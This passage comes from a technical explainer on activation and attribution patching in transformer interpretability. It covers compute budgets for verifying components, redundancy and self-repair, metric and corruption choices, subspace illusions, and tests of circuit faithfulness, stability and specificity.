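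| Verify the top 1,024 | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| Patch 10,000 random sets of the rest | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total for the last three steps | 11,028 | 61,400 |

On one prompt pair, screening and verification take 1,028 passes, which is 538 times fewer than a full sweep. At a hundred passes a second, that is ten seconds instead of an hour and a half. (Leaving out the positions where the two prompts are identical reduces the ratio to 179.)

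The random sets add 10,000 passes, almost ten times as many as the first two steps. Verifying more neurons with those passes would cover less than 2% of the remaining nodes, whereas the random sets provide some evidence about all of them. If the standard error is 0.01, as in the earlier example, the random sets would support a 99% bound of about 0.07, roughly 1% of the 6.5-point change from swapping every activation.

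Adding prompt pairs increases the compute needed for verification but not necessarily for the diagnostic, because each random set can use a different pair. In the table, the diagnostic's share of the total falls from 91% with one pair to 16% with fifty. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that the diagnostic took substantially less compute than verifying 1,024 components on every pair. It may still need more than 10,000 runs if effects vary a lot between prompts, since that variation adds noise.

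The choice of 1,024 is arbitrary, and the right number depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues had to verify 5,664 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B to reduce the total error to 1% on factual recall, but only 32 on subject-verb agreement.

None of this is necessary for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Even with 50 prompt pairs, patching each head at all positions at once takes 7,200 passes, fewer than the 10,000 in the diagnostic. Because this measures every head directly, there are also no false negatives to bound.

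### When a patch is worth its cost

An elementary rule from decision theory can help with the cases in between. It says to verify a component when

$$\text{chance that the estimate misleads} \times \text{harm of the error} > \text{cost of the patch}$$

The compute required is one forward pass per prompt pair. The harm has to be measured in the same unit, as the number of passes the researcher would give up to avoid the error. The rule is only an illustration because any figure for the harm is a judgement.

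Zhang and Wang's test on Pythia-410M gives a rough idea of how likely an estimate is to have a large error. At a threshold of 0.3, about 36% of the flagged estimates had errors above 50%, compared with about 3% of the rest.

In an exploratory search, a researcher might consider avoiding a false lead worth 1,000 passes. With 50 prompt pairs, verifying a component takes 50 passes. An unflagged estimate has an expected harm of 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 passes, so it isn't worth verifying yet, while a flagged estimate has an expected harm of 360 and is. With ten prompt pairs, both are worth verifying. For a small model, 1,000 passes take only ten seconds, so that figure may be too low. Patching a neuron is almost always worthwhile before spending an afternoon studying it. A missed component matters less at this stage, since later searches can still find it.

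Errors in a published circuit claim matter more because other researchers may build on it. If avoiding an error is worth 100,000 passes, even an unflagged estimate has an expected harm of 3,000 passes, far more than the 50 needed to check it. Every component the paper names should therefore be patched on the full set of prompts.

When choosing components to edit, what matters is whether the edit will work. Patching can confirm a component's patch effect, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Verification would therefore prevent little of the harm, and the forward passes are better used to test the edits themselves, including their side effects on other prompts. Missing one suitable component may not matter much either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons and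 found that a few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In many cases, subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

That result also makes it harder to claim that no other component matters, the most demanding of the four uses. Applying the rule to one component at a time gives the wrong answer here. Suppose each of the 551,936 unverified neuron nodes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hiding an important effect, and missing one does harm equivalent to 100,000 passes. The expected harm per node is 1 pass, so patching it on 50 prompt pairs isn't worthwhile. But about 5.5 important nodes would be missing on average, with a total expected harm of about 552,000 passes. The diagnostic covers all the nodes in 10,000 passes, so it is clearly worth running.

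Even so, the diagnostic supports the narrower claim that, with 99% confidence, no remaining neuron has an average effect above, say, 0.07 on these prompts if interactions are small. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results don't apply to behaviour outside the prompt distribution. A component that never matters for sentences about John and Mary could matter a great deal for the same task in another format.

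### Recommendations by unit and prompt set

Kramár and colleagues' recommendations depend on the size of the unit and on whether the researcher has one prompt pair or many.

| Unit | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and outputs of heads | AtP\* | Attribution patching with the query-key fix |
| Neurons, after activation | AtP\* | Plain attribution patching |
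| Whole layers or windows | Ordinary patching, or blocks if there are too many passes | Ordinary patching, or subset sampling if there are too many passes |

They recommend verifying the results of the gradient methods, and adding the diagnostic when a researcher needs more confidence. A researcher who isn't worried about false negatives can skip it.

For edges, they propose the query-key fix and a similar correction for MLPs, which recalculates the activation function instead of using its slope. They leave out GradDrop because looking at edges separately can reveal opposing paths. The query-key fix takes more compute for edges than for nodes. On short prompts of $T$ tokens, it multiplies the main calculation for edges into queries and keys by about $(T+1)/2$, which is 8 for a 15-token prompt. They base this part of the advice on an analysis of compute and did not test accuracy experimentally.

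The other recommendations rest on a small set of prompts and on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Kramár and colleagues think the results probably apply to other language models, but they did not test this. The choice of metric made little difference on IOI, but AtP\* did notably worse with denoising than with noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. A researcher who wants to use AtP\* for denoising should first compare some of its estimates with measured effects.

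Later work, including Zhang and Wang's error rates by unit size, mostly supports the advice about small units. The advice about layers now needs an exception for long prompts, where the RelP results make RelP a reasonable prefilter. On short prompts, patching the layers directly is still better, since a 48-layer model needs only 48 passes per position.

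## What a verified component does not yet show about the circuit

Verification removes the error in a gradient estimate, but the measured patch effect can still be misleading. Patching can have no effect on the output for a component the model relies on, or a large effect for one it doesn't normally use. Even if the list of important components is correct, they may not reproduce the behaviour together, and another set might do so equally well.

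### Redundancy and self-repair

In the earlier toy case, noising missed A and B when C needed a signal from only one of them, and denoising missed them when C needed both. Suppose A and B are heads that send a later head C information about which name to copy, and the logit difference is 3 when C gets the information it needs and −3 when it doesn't. The table shows how much each patch changes the logit difference.

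| Patch | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A alone, or B alone | 0 | −6 |
| Noise A and B together | −6 | −6 |
| Denoise A alone, or B alone | +6 | 0 |
| Denoise A and B together | +6 | +6 |

Measuring the effects more exactly doesn't prevent these misses. Running both the noising and denoising sweeps takes twice the compute and covers these two cases, but it can still miss combinations of them. If C needs a signal from head D and another from either A or B, then noising A has no effect because B replaces it, and denoising A has no effect because D is still corrupted. Only patching A together with another head reveals its role. Patching all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes under two minutes per prompt pair at a hundred passes a second. Neurons form far too many pairs to test them all, so pairwise patching is practical only within a short list of neurons.

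Heimersheim and Nanda describe another limit of denoising. Restoring only a late component can bring back the behaviour, because its clean output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. In the example, denoising C gives +6 whichever heads feed it.

Backups also occur outside the IOI circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups. The 70% figure for backup heads given earlier comes from this paper.

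*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of Pythia-1B compensates when a single head is ablated, using a million tokens of ordinary text. It compared each head's direct contribution to the logits with the change in the logits after ablation. If a head directly adds 1.0 to a logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.3, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.7. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but ablating them still had a small but noticeable effect.

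Self-repair can therefore misrank important heads. The head in this example would rank below one that contributes 0.4 and has no backup. If a gradient estimate had put the first head's effect near 1.0, verification would also make that head look like a false positive.

### How the corrupted prompt and metric affect detection

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel" with "Joe Biden" in a prompt that asks which country the person leads. Patching can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that only detect that the answer should be a country.

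Zhang and Nanda showed that the choice of corruption affects whether patching detects the name mover heads on IOI. They denoised every head of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three main name mover heads, whichever metric they used. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every combination of method and metric detected all three.

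Their explanation is that the two corruptions trace different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the same two names at the start of the sentence but changes which one is repeated. Changing the names at the start alters what the name movers copy. The sweep covered all 144 heads, so a better prefilter could not have found the missing ones.

The metric can also hide components. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11, when they measured probability. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. This head lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 needed for detection. With a stronger corruption that replaced all three names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both negative heads. They still detected both with the logit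 difference, because it has no lower limit.

Noising has the same problem when the probability is close to 1. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.98, removing a head that lowers that probability can raise it by at most 0.02.

### Large effects with the wrong explanation

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can make a patch that damages the model in general look like one that restores the right answer. In the TransformerLens example, the clean prompt had a logit difference of 3.337 and the corrupted prompt −3.202. A denoising patch that left the model with no preference between the names would score 0, which counts as 49% recovery. Looking at the two logits or log-probabilities separately helps show whether the right name became more likely or the wrong one just became less likely.

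Gaussian noise can also produce misleading effects by disrupting the heads that should respond to a patch. Zhang and Nanda found that on clean IOI prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name on average. Swapping one name for another preserved this pattern but reversed the names' roles. Noise split the attention more evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% of it after noise.

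Noise also produced a negative effect for head 10 in layer 0, which normally helps by detecting that a name is repeated. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, probably because the head reads the noised token vectors almost directly. Zhang and Nanda treat this as tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study. Swapping similar names avoids this problem because both prompts are ordinary text.

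A different problem arises when a patch replaces only one direction within a component's activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in which the patched direction combines one direction that differs between the prompts but does not affect the output with another that can affect the output but is dormant (it hardly varies on these prompts).

In a simple case, an activation has two numbers, $d$ and $m$, and the output equals $m$. The clean activation is (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0).

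| Patch into the corrupted run | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| $d$ alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $m$ alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction moves half of the difference in $d$ into $m$, which gives $m$ a value it doesn't have on either prompt. The output changes, even though the component doesn't contribute to the difference between the two prompts. A search for the direction with the largest effect would select this one. Patching the whole component has no effect, which reveals the error here. The same illusion can occur with subspaces of many dimensions, so it matters most for methods that search for directions instead of patching whole heads or neurons.

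### Controls for patching experiments

Negative controls help show whether an effect depends on the particular components and the information in them. Wessel (2026) used several in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, a study of how models continue abstract patterns. In an ABA pattern, for example, the third token repeats the first, whatever the tokens are. With no worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 heads from a run with ten examples raised this to 56%.

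Patching random heads from outside the circuit left accuracy below 1%, so the gain depended on which heads were patched. Wessel also used shuffled donors, which follow the same rule with different tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that apply the rule gave 36% accuracy with shuffled donors and 39% with matching ones. These heads must carry information about the rule, since a shuffled donor doesn't contain the right answer. In Gemma, shuffled donors gave 73% of the gain from matching ones, which suggests that some of the information there is tied to particular tokens.

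Wessel's last control tested whether any disturbance to the model could raise accuracy. Adding a single vector built from the outputs of the important heads raised Gemma's accuracy to 86%, while random vectors of the same length left it at 0.5%.

A random control set should contain as many components as the set being tested, since a smaller set may have less effect because of its size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also match component types. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A control that ignored type would consist almost entirely of attention heads, so it would be a poor comparison for a circuit with many MLP blocks.

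### Testing the components together

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after the researcher removes the same parts from both. It is minimal if every part affects its performance, at least when certain other parts have been removed.

The redundant heads A and B show why a circuit needs all three tests. The circuits below all include C, and D here is a head that the model doesn't use for the task.

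| Heads besides C | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The circuit with only A works on its own. But removing A leaves the full model with B to do the job and leaves the circuit with nothing, so the completeness test detects the missing backup. In the second circuit, removing either A or B has an effect only once the other is gone.

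A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing each pair of heads in turn, from both the circuit and the model, takes 650 passes per prompt pair. At a hundred passes a second, 50 prompt pairs take about five and a half minutes. Larger subsets require sampling or a search.

A circuit can also score as faithful by accident. If the helpful components add 5 to the logit difference and the harmful ones subtract 2, the model's logit difference is 3. A circuit with three fifths of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful components also has a logit difference of 3. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalizes such a circuit if its other predictions differ from the model's, but it also penalizes differences unrelated to the task.

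Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
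- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits deliberately built into small models passed all three tests. Researchers had found four other circuits in trained transformers. The one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for Python docstrings passed only minimality, and the ones for IOI and greater-than passed none. All four were still far better than random subnetworks.

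These results are hard to interpret as simple passes and failures. Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a small sample makes passing easier. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so a backup edge can look unnecessary. This may partly explain why the IOI circuit failed, since it includes backup heads.

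### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A faithfulness score also depends on which connections the evaluation leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean activations only on the edges selected for the circuit. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges clean if the circuit includes at least one of them. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit contains one, source-level evaluation also keeps the other 99 clean.

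Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference on a copying task. The model sees five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band in the training data, and a fifth was a mixed control. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples of words per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

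Evaluating the edges shared by all five conditions at source level raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. In the largest model, these edges appeared to be nearly a complete mechanism at source level, although the edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%.

The 85-point gap applies to this shared core, not to whole circuits. In the largest model, whole circuits already averaged 88% edge-level accuracy on their own frequency band, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The choice of evaluation matters most for circuits with many missing edges, which are also the most important ones for a faithfulness test to catch.

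The study also compared a gradient-based method, EAP-IG, with a patching method, ACDC. In models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so its top edges may not form connected paths. ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still absent.

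### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found differed a lot in structure. They compared circuits by Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, the index averaged 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and was only 0.39 for circuits from the same band with different words.

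Redundancy can explain this. If paths A and B can each carry the necessary information and ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B still carries that information. B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. A slightly different set of prompts can lead ACDC to remove B and keep A. Both circuits pass an exact test of their edges, but neither is the only circuit that works.

The functional tests support this explanation. Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one frequency band. In the largest model, adding them to the shared core raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 points on the other conditions. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

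However, the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits found on rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others.

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from memory, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests found no similar result for word frequency, which is therefore reasonably good evidence of a shared mechanism, at least for edges between whole components. The tests did not cover specialization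 within a component or at individual token positions.

### Variation between prompts and samples

Even exact patch effects vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every edge of GPT-2 small individually and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For EAP estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

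Averaging removes much of this variation. With 100 prompts, the uncertainty in the average is about 5% if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if it equals the mean. That is precise enough to identify an edge far above the cutoff, but edges close to it can easily move in or out of the circuit.

To test how much the selected circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and reran EAP-IG. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts, the index was 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

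Changing the scoring method and other settings in some cases produced circuits with almost no edges in common. Some of these comparisons involve very poor circuits, though. For IOI in a chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, a nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the six-edge reference circuit, but both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Such comparisons are good evidence that the settings affect which circuit is found, but weak evidence that the model has several good circuits for the task.

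Some of the variation comes from the prompts rather than the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it analyses each template separately. It also presents CEAP, a method whose circuits are about as faithful as those from EAP-IG and at least as stable under resampling, so better estimation can remove part of the instability. When templates give different circuits, a transfer test like that of Bayat Makou and colleagues is still needed to show whether the difference affects what the circuits do.

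### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use resampling to guarantee that small changes to the prompt set won't change a circuit. Their procedure works with any method that selects components or edges.

1. Delete each prompt with probability $p$ and run the selection method on those that remain.
2. Repeat this with 1,000 random deletions and count how often the method selects each edge.
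3. Keep an edge if its selection rate is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its rejection rate is reliably above $\tau$.
4. Leave the other edges undecided and omit them from the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions in the third step stay the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

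With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the guarantee covers only one change. Deleting 99% of the prompts each time would raise this to 59 changes, but would leave the selection method with a hundredth of the data.

In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. On prompts from a different distribution for a harder version of IOI, they were 91% accurate, compared with 85% for EAP-IG circuits. Reusing saved passes kept the runtime to about 2.4 times that of a single EAP-IG run.

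The certificate guarantees that the selection is stable, but not that the selected edges matter. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient errors often have the same sign across prompts, so the procedure could certify an edge that EAP-IG consistently overestimates. It could also consistently exclude both members of a redundant pair. The guarantee does not cover faithfulness, which Anani and colleagues measured separately.

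### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can also be stable and necessary without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG and RelP to select the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then formed a task circuit from the units selected for at least half the prompts.

| | Whole heads and MLPs | MLP neurons |
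|---|---|---|
| Median share of one prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Damage from ablating the task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits | About the same | Much greater |

For circuits of heads and MLPs found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For those found with RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. A large drop in accuracy after ablating such a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task.

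The size of the units explains part of this result. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so 10% is about 23 components. The EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models were over 90% MLPs, and Gemma-2-2B has only 26 MLPs, so circuits for any two tasks must overlap heavily, even if the tasks use different neurons inside those MLPs.

Neuron circuits were much more specific, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that neurons selected for one domain mattered less for others. But the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only a small part of the circuit for any one prompt, so verifying a neuron's average effect doesn't show that the model uses it on a typical prompt.

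The selection method also had a large influence on which components were included in a circuit. When EAP-IG and RelP were used to find circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Overlap between two circuits can therefore come from the method used to find them as well as from the model.

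### Checks after component verification

The checks below address these problems after the researcher has verified the individual components.

| Check | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Patch in both directions, and patch pairs from the short list | Missing a component because another can replace it |
| Repeat the sweep with a different corrupted prompt | Missing a component whose information the first corruption left unchanged |
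| Compare metrics, and look at each answer's logit separately | Effects that the metric hides, or that come from general damage |
| Patch the whole component as well as a direction within it | A subspace illusion |
| Use shuffled donors | An effect that comes only from copying the answer |
| Patch random sets matched in size and type | An effect that any similar set would have |
| Patch every edge outside the circuit at once | A circuit that relies on connections it omits |
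| Remove the same parts from the circuit and the model | Missing backups |
| Remove parts of the circuit, alone and in groups | Unnecessary parts |
| Find the circuit again on resampled prompts | Edges selected because of a few prompts |
| Test the circuit on other conditions | Mistaking a different structure for a different mechanism |
| Ablate the circuits of other tasks | Mistaking general-purpose components for task-specific ones |

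Most of these tests take little compute once the circuit is small. Patching everything outside it takes one pass per prompt pair, the same as verifying a single component, so it is a sensible first test. Finding the circuit again can take much more compute. The 75 ACDC circuits in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours, or almost ten each. A practical compromise is to use gradients for the repeated searches and patching to check the edges that keep appearing.
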